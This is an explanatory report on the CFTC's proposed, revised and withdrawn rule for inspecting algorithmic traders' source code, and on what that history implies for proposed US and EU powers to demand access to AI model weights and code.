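# The CFTC's Attempt to Inspect Trading Source Code, and What It Implies for Government Access to AI Models

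## What the CFTC proposed, revised and withdrew

In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and other derivatives markets, proposed rules called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. One clause would have let the agency inspect the source code of firms that trade by algorithm on request. The agency softened that clause in 2016 and withdrew the whole proposal in 2020. The dispute over the clause was about the terms on which a regulator may see a firm's most valuable software, a question governments now face again with artificial intelligence.

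The software at issue in 2015 was source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write to create a program. A trading firm's source code sets out when and how much the firm buys and sells, so a rival who read it could copy the firm's strategy or trade against it. Firms therefore guard their code as a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For an AI developer, the nearest counterpart is a model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who has them can run the model.

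A US agency that wants such material can issue an administrative subpoena, a formal demand for documents. A recipient who thinks the demand is too broad can challenge it in court before complying. Inspection on request is simpler for the agency because the law requires a firm to keep certain records and lets the regulator look at them without a subpoena. The CFTC also makes special calls, which are demands for information to support market oversight, outside any enforcement investigation.

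The CFTC could obtain source code by subpoena before 2015, and it kept that power after 2020. It had used the power often enough before 2015 that its chairman could vouch for how it had protected the code. The dispute was about procedure and safeguards, especially whether a firm could object before handing anything over.

### The events behind the rule

The CFTC's rules dated from a time when people shouted orders at one another in trading pits, but by 2015 pit trading had almost disappeared. The CFTC (2015) found that, over roughly two years to October 2014, more than 95 percent of trading on US futures exchanges ran through electronic platforms. Algorithms were on at least one side of over 60 percent of the volume. Their share was almost 80 percent in currency futures and at least 38 percent in farm products. Timothy Massad, then the Commission's chairman, said that traders who connected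 directly to the exchanges and were not registered with the agency did about 35 percent of all futures trading.

The agency prominently cited two accidents in its case. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the prices of US shares and stock-index futures plunged and recovered within minutes. A large selling program that was not set to account for price or time kept sending orders as prices moved far outside their normal daily range. In 2012 Knight Capital, a securities firm, made a coding error in the program that routed its share orders, and then installed new code incorrectly. The program built up unintended positions. Knight lost more than $460 million, and share prices swung at almost 150 companies.

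Both cases are better evidence for rules on testing and risk limits than for a new right to read code. Investigators used their existing powers to work out what had gone wrong. Knight's failure was also in the stock market, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates. The SEC faulted how Knight tested and installed its software, and the CFTC cited that finding to defend its own testing requirements.

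The rulemaking began in September 2013 with a concept release, which an agency uses to seek public comment before drafting a rule. It covered risk controls, testing and the supervision of automated trading. Fifteen respondents wanted broad principles at most, arguing that detailed requirements would soon be outdated. The advocacy groups Better Markets, Americans for Financial Reform and the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy wanted detailed requirements. This disagreement was still unresolved when the Commission abandoned the plan seven years later.

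### The 2015 proposal

All three commissioners then in office, Massad, Sharon Bowen and J. Christopher Giancarlo, voted for the proposal, which the agency published on December 17, 2015. Most of it concerned risk controls rather than access to source code. It would have required the trading firm, the broker that cleared the firm's trades and the exchange each to limit the size, price and frequency of orders. Trading firms would also have had to test their algorithms, watch them in real time and be able to shut them off at once.

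These duties would have applied to "AT Persons", the algorithmic trading firms that Regulation AT would have covered. They included brokers, fund managers and others already registered with the CFTC. They also included firms that traded only their own money through a direct connection to an exchange, and these firms would have had to register for the first time. The CFTC expected about 420 AT Persons, including about 100 new registrants.

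The code provision, § 1.81(a)(1)(vi), was the last of six policies on developing and testing software. It would have required each AT Person to maintain a "source code repository" with copies of all the code it used in live trading. The repository had to include an audit trail of material changes, showing who had made each one, when, and for what coding purpose. The CFTC believed that the industry already followed most of these practices. The trouble came from the requirement at the end of the item that the firm keep the repository and "make it available for inspection, in accordance with § 1.31".

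Section 1.31 is the CFTC's general rule on records. As the agency explained in the Federal Register (2017), it governs how firms store and produce the records that other regulations require them to keep. An earlier version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Books and records; keeping and inspection*, required firms to keep records for five years and opened them to "any representative of the Commission or the United States Department of Justice". The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still gives both agencies access.

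This short cross-reference would have given a firm's trading algorithm the same legal status as its order tickets. CFTC staff or the Justice Department could have asked to see the code without a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners.

The firm would have held the repository, but a number of readers thought the government would. The CFTC (2016) later said that it had never intended to store code itself or with a third party, or to collect it routinely. The 2015 text had made the misreading easy, because it did not define source code and the code provision had no confidentiality terms of its own. The agency asked the public eight questions about § 1.81, on matters such as cost, common practice and the burden on small firms, but none was about the government's access to code. That suggests the drafters saw the provision as ordinary record-keeping, updated for firms that made their decisions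 in software.

### The 2016 revision

The proposal drew 54 comment letters. CFTC staff then held a public roundtable on June 10, 2016, and reopened the comment period for two weeks, which brought in another 19. Trading firms and exchanges objected strongly to the access provision, and many asked the agency to rely on subpoenas alone. The Commission issued a revised proposal on November 7, 2016, the day before the presidential election, and published it on November 25. Massad and Bowen voted for it, and Giancarlo voted against it, chiefly because of its source code provision.

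The revision took code out of § 1.31 altogether and gave it a section of its own, § 1.84. An AT Person would have had to keep three kinds of record for five years, in their original format:

- the source code it used for algorithmic trading;
- records of material changes to that code;
- log files, which record in order what the trading system did.

The CFTC added the logs after commenters pointed out that code alone may not explain why a system behaved as it did on a given day. A program responds to market data and its settings, which the log records. The 2015 draft would have required every firm to create an audit trail, but under the revised proposal a firm would have had to keep change records and logs only if it produced them in the ordinary course of business.

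This time the agency defined source code, as commands in a programming language that people can read. The definition also included, at a minimum, scripts, formulas, configuration files, logic built into electronic circuits, and the parameters that a firm feeds into its trading system. It therefore covered the numbers that tune a trading program as well as the program's instructions. It excluded the code of general-purpose tools, so a trader who worked out a formula in Excel would not have had to produce the code for Excel itself. The exclusion did not extend to specialist trading software. A firm that used a supplier's algorithm could rely on the supplier's certificate for some purposes, but it remained responsible for making sure that someone kept the code and produced it on demand.

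Under § 1.84 of the revised proposal, the CFTC would have needed either a subpoena or a special call to obtain source code, and the commissioners would have had to vote to approve the special call before anyone at the agency saw any code. This was a real concession because, as Massad explained, CFTC staff could normally ask for any record that a registered firm had to keep, and the surveillance division had issued special calls on its own authority for many years. The commissioners could then have authorized the director of the Division of Market Oversight to carry out the call and decide in what form the firm should produce the records.

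The special call still differed from a subpoena in purpose and in the firm's ability to contest it. The CFTC associated subpoenas with investigations into possible violations of the law. It wanted the special call for occasions such as a sudden market disruption, when its staff might need to understand an algorithm without suspecting anyone of an offense. Section 1.84 required the firm to produce the records promptly and at its own expense, and it contained no procedure for contesting the call first. The Commission's vote was an internal check on special calls, but it did not provide the outside check that a subpoena adds.

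The draft also covered security in less detail than access. Section 1.84 applied section 8(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which forbids the agency to disclose trade secrets, but the CFTC acknowledged that section 8 would have applied anyway. In its commentary, the agency said staff might read the code at the firm's premises, accept it on secure storage media or a computer with no network connection, or move it to the agency's own secure systems. The text of the rule did not require any of these precautions.

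The revision also covered far fewer firms. Some commenters had warned that the 2015 definitions would cover thousands of traders, so the CFTC added a volume threshold. A firm would have counted as an AT Person only if it and its affiliates together traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day across all US futures exchanges over six months, though smaller firms could opt in. The agency estimated that about 120 firms would qualify. Trading is concentrated enough for so small a group to matter. According to Massad, the ten most active firms accounted for about 60 percent of trading in British pound futures on the evening after Britain voted to leave the European Union.

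### Congress and the change of majority

Comments on the revised proposal were due by January 24, 2017, four days after a new president took office. The agency received 27 letters. Massad left, and Giancarlo, who had cast the dissenting vote, chaired the agency until Heath Tarbert succeeded him in July 2019. The proposal remained formally pending during those years, but the commission never held a final vote on it.

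In January 2017 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 238, the Commodity End-User Relief Act, which would have reauthorized the CFTC and required it to issue a subpoena before compelling anyone to produce source code. The Senate did not pass the bill, so whether to require a subpoena remained the Commission's decision. The Protection of Source Code Act, introduced in the House later that year, would have placed the same condition on the SEC, but it did not become law either.

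### The 2020 withdrawal

By the summer of 2020 none of the commissioners who had voted on Regulation AT was still in office, and the majority had passed from Democrats to Republicans. Tarbert, Brian Quintenz and Dawn Stump voted to withdraw both proposals. Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz voted against. The notice, which the Commission issued on June 29 and published in the Federal Register (2020) on July 15, did more than close the file. In it the Commission expressly rejected three policies:

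- requiring firms to register because of how they traded or connected to the market, even though they held no customers' money and did not act as intermediaries;
- compelling those firms to produce source code without a subpoena;
- prescribing the types of risk control that exchanges, brokers and others must use.

The Commission also announced that it would not pursue future proposals to make market participants divulge source code or other intellectual property "absent a subpoena". This declaration of policy does not bind later commissioners, who could propose such a rule again, and it left the subpoena power unchanged.

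The withdrawal notice gives only brief reasoning on source code and does not separately assess the special call, the compromise proposed in 2016. Tarbert described Regulation AT as requiring firms to hand over code on request, which fits the 2015 draft well but omits the commissioners' vote that the 2016 draft required. The notice's summary of the comment letters lists only objections, although the CFTC had recorded in 2016 that several commenters favored making source code a required record.

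Neither dissenter defended access without a subpoena. Behnam wrote that a separate vote to withdraw a proposal the Commission had issued unanimously was highly unusual and would damage the agency's habit of working across party lines. He thought that dislike of a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. He cited a reported tenfold rise in Eurodollar futures message traffic in the autumn of 2019, which he said mandatory risk controls could well have prevented. Berkovitz conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far" but thought its approach to risk controls, and the comments on it, were still worth using.

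The commissioners voted at the same time on a replacement, the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which apply to exchanges and not directly to trading firms. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, must put risk controls on all electronic orders, and must promptly notify the CFTC of any significant disruption. As proposed, an exchange would comply if its rules and controls were reasonably designed to meet these aims. Berkovitz supported publishing the principles for comment. Behnam opposed the principles as well as the withdrawal. He noted that they were three sentences long, while Regulation AT's rule text had filled more than six pages, and that the Commission itself had said exchanges' existing practices might already satisfy them. The Commission adopted the principles in December 2020, largely as proposed. They give the CFTC no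 new access to source code.

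## The arguments over access without a subpoena

When the Commission withdrew Regulation AT in 2020, it gave few reasons for insisting on a subpoena. Commissioner Giancarlo, who cast the only vote against the revised proposal, had made the fullest case for one in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (Giancarlo, 2016). He conceded that the CFTC could already obtain source code by subpoena, but objected that the new rule would give the code's owners no say. He also doubted that the agency could keep the code safe, and he expected regulators around the world to copy the rule. Trading firms and software suppliers also objected that the agency would learn little from the code.

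### Due process

Giancarlo argued that a subpoena lets the owner of the code challenge the scope, timing and manner of the government's demand and claim any legal privilege. He said a special call would have allowed none of this, and he did not think a vote of the commissioners could replace the owner's right to object. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring pointed out in Crowell Trade Secrets Trends that the draft also gave the commissioners no guidance on when to approve a call.

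The difference matters because an agency cannot enforce an administrative subpoena on its own. If a firm refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court for an order, and the firm can put its objections to a judge before it faces any penalty. The judge can also issue a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. FIA (2017), the trade association for futures brokers, exchanges and trading firms, cited both protections as reasons for insisting on a subpoena.

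A firm that goes to court will usually lose, though. Judges have given agencies wide latitude since the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order, and the producers refused. The Court sided with the agency, holding that a judge should enforce such a demand if it falls within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information. The agency need not suspect an offense and may ask just to check that a company is obeying the law. Courts apply the same test to subpoenas. FIA wanted the government to make "a reasonable showing of cause" before it saw any code, which is more than *Morton Salt* requires.

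The constitutional argument for some kind of prior review is stronger. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, decided six months before the CFTC published its first proposal, the Supreme Court (2015) struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest records to the police on demand. The Court held that the subject of an administrative search must have an opportunity for review by a neutral decision-maker before complying. A judge need not examine every demand. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* notes that officers who reasonably suspect tampering may seize the records while a court considers the challenge.

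The special call looks vulnerable under this rule, since a firm could not contest it first and commissioners who vote on their own staff's request are hardly neutral. The CFTC's best defense would have been the exception for closely regulated industries. But the Court refused to extend that exception to hotels and, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2015) noted, counted only four businesses that had ever qualified: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Futures trading fits the exception better than hotels do, since Congress has long required registered firms to keep their books open to the CFTC. No court decided the question, because the CFTC's rule never took effect.

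Giancarlo's argument also applies to more than he seems to have intended. CFTC staff already inspect a registered firm's other records without a subpoena or even a vote. If a special call for code denies due process, those inspections would seem to deny it too. Massad, the chairman, made a similar point in his statement attached to the revised proposal. According to the CFTC, its surveillance staff had long reviewed confidential material such as trading strategies, inventory levels and production expectations, and Massad thought nobody should be able to "hide behind their machines". Americans for Financial Reform agreed. According to *Commenters weigh in on CFTC's revised Regulation AT proposal* (Powell, 2017), the group regarded source code as a trading strategy, and regulators have always been able to inspect trading strategies.

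The law firm Crow & Cushing, in Markets Media's *The CFTC (Still) Wants Your Intellectual Property*, answered that ordinary records show what a trader has already done, while code shows what the trader intends to do. This distinction is fair but incomplete, since a company's production expectations also concern the future. Code differs mainly in degree, because it sets out the whole strategy and a thief could use it immediately.

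The CFTC had more trouble explaining why it needed a new power. Bart Chilton, a former commissioner, wrote in Markets Media's *CFTC Algo-Trading Code Rule Would Set Wrong Precedent* (2016) that he had cast dozens of votes on subpoenas and that issuing one was "not an onerous endeavor". Modern Markets Initiative (2017), an advocacy group for automated trading, said it knew of no case in which the CFTC had been denied a subpoena or a subpoena had failed to produce the information the agency needed. Giancarlo added that a special call would be no faster than a subpoena because both required a vote.

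The agency based its argument on the distinction between investigating offenses and overseeing markets. FIA answered that nothing in the Commodity Exchange Act prevented the CFTC from adopting a subpoena procedure for surveillance as well. FIA's argument was stronger, particularly because *Morton Salt* does not require an agency to suspect an offense before it issues a subpoena.

But the ease of obtaining a subpoena also weakens the opponents' case. If the commissioners readily approve subpoenas and judges readily enforce them, firms stood to lose only a modest protection under the special call. That protection is useful mainly in bargaining, because an agency that wants to avoid a court hearing has a reason to agree with the firm on who reads the code and where.

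Giancarlo had a stronger argument about what would happen to the code afterward. Nothing in § 1.84 stopped the surveillance staff from passing it to the Division of Enforcement, whose lawyers could then read it without a subpoena. He expected this to become routine. The CFTC distinguished surveillance from investigation but had not written that distinction into the rule. FIA noted that the agency also meant to take code out of § 1.31, but the draft neither amended that section nor made § 1.84 the only way to obtain code. CFTC staff and the Justice Department could arguably still have asked for it as an ordinary record. Adding a sentence or two to the rule would have closed both gaps.

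A subpoena cannot recover code that a firm has already deleted. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, agreed with the CFTC that firms should have to preserve their code and track material changes to it. Crow & Cushing proposed combining such a duty with the existing subpoena power. This was a better compromise than the special call because it would have preserved the evidence without removing the owner's right to object. The CFTC dropped the preservation duty along with the rest of Regulation AT in 2020.

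### Security

Giancarlo could cite several recent breaches. In the six months after the first proposal, hackers broke into networks at the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Intruders had earlier taken 21.5 million personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, which failed a security audit six months after it discovered the breach. A week before the commissioners voted on the revision, news broke that a former employee of a federal bank regulator had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring and could not find the drives.

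None of these incidents involved trading code, and all happened at other agencies. Chilton had examples from the CFTC itself. Hackers had broken into its systems while he was a commissioner, putting the staff's personal data at risk, and researchers working with the agency's economist had improperly released sensitive information.

Modern Markets Initiative raised the most relevant case, in which the SEC's inspector general investigated an allegation that an SEC supervisor had requested trading code from firms unnecessarily and downloaded it onto a personal computer. This was only an allegation, but it concerned the same kind of code the CFTC wanted to inspect, and stronger defenses against hackers would not have stopped an insider. A few months later, Better Markets (2017) wrote that regulators had never abused this type of oversight, and did not mention the SEC case. The Mercatus Center's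 *The Potential Effects of Reg AT*, a comment letter from a research center at George Mason University, had already warned that government employees who read the code might later join a private firm or trade on their own accounts.

Giancarlo wanted the rule to require precautions that the CFTC had mentioned only in its commentary, such as reading code at the owner's premises or on offline computers. He also wanted the agency to return the code after its review. The agency preferred to choose its precautions case by case, and replied that the law already protected confidential information. Its rules forbid current and former staff to disclose such material, and federal employees who reveal trade secrets can face fines, dismissal and prison.

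Penalties of this kind may deter a dishonest employee, but as the Crowell lawyers observed, they do nothing to secure a computer network. The CFTC had a reasonable case for flexibility in choosing precautions, since a quick look at one module may not need the same arrangements as a month-long review, but that does not explain why the rule set no minimum. FIA asked the agency to bind itself by writing the safeguards into the rule.

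FIA also pointed out a problem with returning the code. Any copy the CFTC received would probably count as a federal record, which the agency could destroy only under National Archives rules or a court order. Reading the code at the firm would avoid this problem and most of the risk from hackers, which makes it the most valuable of Giancarlo's suggestions.

The security argument is good, but it supports limits on how the government holds code more than it supports a subpoena requirement. Subpoenaed code is exposed to the same hackers and careless employees as code obtained without a subpoena, unless a judge or an agreement with the firm imposes conditions. The 2020 withdrawal left firms exposed to those risks because it set no standards for handling subpoenaed code.

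### Usefulness

Some commenters told the CFTC that its staff would not understand trading code or that the agency lacked the resources to study it. Others said code alone could not explain an incident. That objection had led the agency to add log files to the revised proposal.

FIA then opposed the requirement to keep logs as well, saying that some firms would have to store enormous amounts of data for five years and that the CFTC could do "very little" with it. The industry as a whole had therefore argued that code was of little use without logs and that logs were not worth keeping. The complaint about storage costs was fair, but the CFTC had asked only for logs that firms already produced in the ordinary course of business. Fidessa (2017), a supplier of trading software, considered this limit crucial to balancing cost against oversight and found the definition of log files appropriate.

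Better Markets thought the code was indispensable. A manipulative strategy may show up only in a particular combination of bids, offers and cancelled orders, and a regulator who does not know what to look for will probably miss it. The group called reconstructing an algorithm from market data alone an "impossible task". It also pointed to how long regulators had taken to explain the flash crash. Its proposal went well beyond either CFTC draft. It would have required firms to make their code available in real time, archive every material update and translate the code into plain language, with stiff penalties for misrepresenting what the code did.

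Part of this is an argument for better market data. If cancelled orders are the missing evidence, a regulator can collect records of them without reading anyone's code, and Massad said the CFTC needed to improve its analysis of order messages. But even complete order data cannot show why a program acted as it did or how it would act in new conditions. Code can help with both, and is most useful after a disruption, when staff know which program and which few minutes to examine. The case for real-time access is much weaker, because staff would have had to follow constant code changes at about 120 firms without a particular question in mind, and every copy of the code would have added to the security risk.

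Several in the industry preferred giving the CFTC explanations of their code to giving it the code itself. Fidessa wanted the CFTC to rely on a plain-English account of what a trading system does. Modern Markets Initiative recommended the 2015 guidance of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which advises firms to archive versions of their code and keep a basic summary of it. A summary is far quicker to read than code, but it describes what the firm believes its program does, and after an accident that belief often turns out to be wrong. Knight Capital would not have described its faulty order-routing program accurately on the morning it failed. Summaries would have helped CFTC staff decide where to look, but the staff would still have needed the code to check whether the summaries were accurate.

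Many traders could not have produced the code, because they did not own it. Trading Technologies, a software supplier, told the CFTC's 2016 roundtable that it did not let customers see its source code. The Alternative Investment Management Association, another hedge fund group, warned that suppliers would stop serving AT Persons if the rule forced them to disclose their code.

The CFTC did not want firms to escape its standards by buying software instead of writing it, so the 2016 draft held them responsible for producing a supplier's code. Giancarlo objected that this made firms liable for something they did not control. The suppliers' certificates also raised practical difficulties. FIA noted that one trading system may combine parts from several suppliers, who depend on other suppliers. Fidessa said the makers of its network equipment have no idea how it interacts with trading algorithms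 and would be very unlikely to certify that it complied.

The CFTC had a sound aim but put the duty on the wrong party. The industry favored subpoenas, which can go directly to whoever holds the code. For software from outside suppliers, subpoenas would also have worked better for the agency.

### Precedent

Giancarlo expected the SEC to copy the rule, and agencies outside finance to follow. He wrote that the Federal Communications Commission might demand the code of Apple's iPhone, the Federal Trade Commission might seek the software that Google and Facebook use to match content to users, and the Department of Transportation might want the code that steers Tesla's cars. Chilton thought that state and local agencies could join in, affecting tens of thousands of businesses. Massad rejected the slippery slope metaphor and said that the CFTC faced an "uphill climb" to catch up with its markets.

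The prediction that other U.S. agencies would follow the CFTC is legally weak. The CFTC relied on the Commodity Exchange Act, which lets its inspectors examine the books of registered firms. A CFTC rule would have given the Federal Communications Commission no power over Apple, and every other agency would have needed its own authority from Congress. The rule could still have set a political example, but the CFTC never adopted it, so nobody can say how many agencies would have followed.

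Foreign governments do not need authority from American statutes, so the rule might have had more influence as an example abroad than at home. Giancarlo said that the German chancellor wanted her government to examine the software of Google and Facebook, and that China had already tried to obtain the source code of US technology firms. He argued that adopting Regulation AT would "make a mockery" of the objections the United States had made to the Chinese demands.

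The two demands were less alike than he suggested. China's draft rules covered technology that companies sold to Chinese banks, so a foreign supplier would have had to disclose its code to enter the market. The CFTC wanted to examine the code that a firm was using to trade, chiefly after an unusual event, and would have treated American and foreign firms the same way.

American trade negotiators later made a similar distinction in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect on July 1, 2020, two days after the Commission issued its withdrawal notice. Article 19.16 forbids each country to demand the source code of software owned by a company from either of the other two, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. But it lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its code and make it available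 for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court proceeding. The regulator must have safeguards against unauthorized disclosure.

Article 19.16 does not require a subpoena. A special call about a particular market disruption would probably have counted as a specific inspection or examination, while the standing real-time access that Better Markets wanted probably would not. The United States agreed to oppose source code demands as a condition of trade while still allowing its own regulators to inspect code, so Giancarlo overstated the conflict between these positions. But the treaty makes such inspections subject to safeguards, which supports his complaint that the CFTC should have put specific protections in the rule.

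## Powers to demand access to AI models

Governments that want to inspect AI models face procedural questions that the CFTC only partly answered in 2016: what a developer must hand over, who decides to request it, whether the developer can object first, who keeps the material, and what happens if the developer refuses. Two bills in the US Congress would settle these questions very differently. US federal agencies now test models under voluntary agreements, while the European Union already has binding powers.

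The depth of access also varies. With query access, a tester can send inputs to a model and read its outputs without holding its weights. Handing over the weights would also let a government alter the model and create another copy that could be stolen.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The most demanding proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every developer of such a system would have to take part and give the Energy Secretary, "on request", the materials the program needs, including the system's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its design.

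The Secretary alone would decide what to request. The material must be "necessary to carry out the program", but the program has wide aims. Besides testing models, it would recommend containment measures and develop options for government oversight, including "potential nationalization". A developer could therefore be giving its weights to the office drawing up options for nationalizing its work. The duty to hand over material could begin before a model was finished, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a large enough training run.

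A developer that refused could not deploy its system, even as open source, and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the ban would matter more than the minimum fine. But the ban would depend on whether the developer cooperated, not on whether its model was safe. A developer that handed over everything could release a model even if it had done badly in the tests, and good results would not lift the ban on a developer that withheld its training data.

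The bill has no procedure for contesting a request and no protection for trade secrets. It does not specify where the department would store weights, who could use them or when it would delete them. Testing would be "classified", as would outside assessments where feasible, but the bill does not classify the developer's own materials or set terms for the outside assessors. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill does not specify what would happen to the weights collected by then. General laws against disclosing trade secrets would still apply, as the CFTC said of trading code. A developer could also ask a court to block an unlawful request, but fines could accumulate while it waited. The bill's procedure is close to that of the CFTC's 2015 draft and lacks the commissioners' vote that the agency added in 2016.

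The sponsors argue in the bill's statement of purposes that Congress needs test results before it can regulate well. This is a good reason to make testing compulsory, but a weaker one for letting the Secretary ask for weights at the outset. Many tests need only query access, and the bill does not require the program to try query access first.

The more serious objection concerns storage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that malicious actors might target federal systems that held sensitive details about models. That warning was about a much milder executive order, and the danger would be greater for a program that could collect the weights of every leading American model. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

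### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would leave most of the inspection to private organizations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its text comes from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The full House had not taken it up by September 17, when Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the floor. This bill will also lapse in January unless it becomes law.

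The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and sets duties by the size of the company. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it was following its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire an independent verification organization. These organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and report at least every six months. Section 6 makes the duties cumulative, so the largest companies would face both reviews. The department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the bill would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computation.

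Auditors and verification organizations would get access to the records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. Section 4 would let a developer require auditors to read material on its premises and forbid them to copy or remove it. Section 5 would give verification organizations somewhat stronger rights. A developer could impose only reasonable security terms, narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the organization would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access.

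Neither section names model weights among the things an assessor may see, but Section 9, which would stop states from imposing their own audits, lists "model weights, training data, source code". A developer could therefore argue that Congress knew how to name weights and chose not to. An assessor could reply that the general wording covers anything the assessor reasonably needs, which for some tests might include the weights. The wording favors the assessor, but only if the assessor can explain why query access to the model would not be enough.

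The government would get less access than the assessors. Under section 4, the developer would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions, including the audit report, but the Attorney General could see only the redacted version. Section 5 entitles both officials to the unredacted assessment report and its "supporting materials" on request, without a subpoena. The bill does not define supporting materials, though it requires the developer and the organization to keep them for five years. The officials could ask for code or weights if the assessors had copied them into their files, but could request little more than the test results if the assessors had tested the model on the developer's computers and taken away only those results.

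Under section 5, a very large developer that refused a verification organization access could owe up to $1 million for each day of refusal. Oddly, this fine does not cover violations of the provision that entitles the government to unredacted materials. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction to enforce that provision, so a developer that refused would get a hearing before it had to comply. A subpoena offers roughly the same protection, although nothing in the bill suggests that its drafters intended this.

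The bill also protects confidentiality much better than S. 2938. The Commerce Department would have to write rules for handling sensitive information securely and protecting trade secrets. Reports and supporting materials given to the Under Secretary would be exempt from freedom of information requests, though the exemption does not mention material given to the Attorney General. Verification organizations would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, but that immunity does not appear to cover an ordinary leak of a developer's secrets.

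### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate access rules for AI systems with sensitive uses and for the general-purpose models that many of them are built on. Both sets of rules start with access to documents and allow deeper access later.

Article 74(13) lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products for compliance, see the source code of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The authority must give reasons, it must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements, and it must have exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. A separate paragraph of the Act gives authorities access to documentation and training data without this last condition. The CFTC's drafts did not require the agency to try other methods before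 demanding source code.

Article 74(13) has applied since August 2, 2026, under the Act's original timetable, but it is useful only once developers have to meet the high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed postponing those requirements to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National authorities would then have little reason to demand source code until the requirements took effect.

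The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an application programming interface, which is a form of query access, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. Its wording may be broad enough to include them, but the Commission would have to defend that reading.

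The Commission gained these powers on August 2, 2026, too recently for the EU's courts to have ruled on their scope. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act, so the powers matter most for newer models.

A developer has some chance to object before it hands anything over. EU product law gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before an authority takes a decision against it, except in urgent cases, and the AI Act extends this right to the makers of general-purpose models. The right would apply to a request for access only if the request counted as such a decision. The Commission must also hear a developer before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The maximum fine for refusing to provide documents or access to a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide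 annual turnover, whichever is higher. National penalties for breaching the main duties on high-risk systems can reach the same level.

The Act's rules on storage are stricter than those in either American bill. Article 78 requires authorities to request only what is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it once they no longer need it.

### Voluntary access in the United States

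U.S. government testers already get access to AI models before the public does, but by agreement. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, announced the first such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after release. NIST (2026) announced expanded agreements in May 2026. Its testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified environments.

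These descriptions do not establish whether the testers hold the weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and still let testers query a version without safeguards. Classified testing makes a transfer of the weights more likely, because the model has to run somewhere the classified network can reach. Even then, the developer or a cloud company could operate the system and give government staff only query access.

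The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, is no clearer about access, which it does not define. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order requires appropriate protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, including protection against insiders, which is more than S. 2938 offers. The Congressional Research Service expected that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data.

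The details are in a document that is not public. The administration finished the testing plans in early August, but *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a voluntary accord President Trump and six AI companies signed in September deals with internal controls, audits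 and board oversight.

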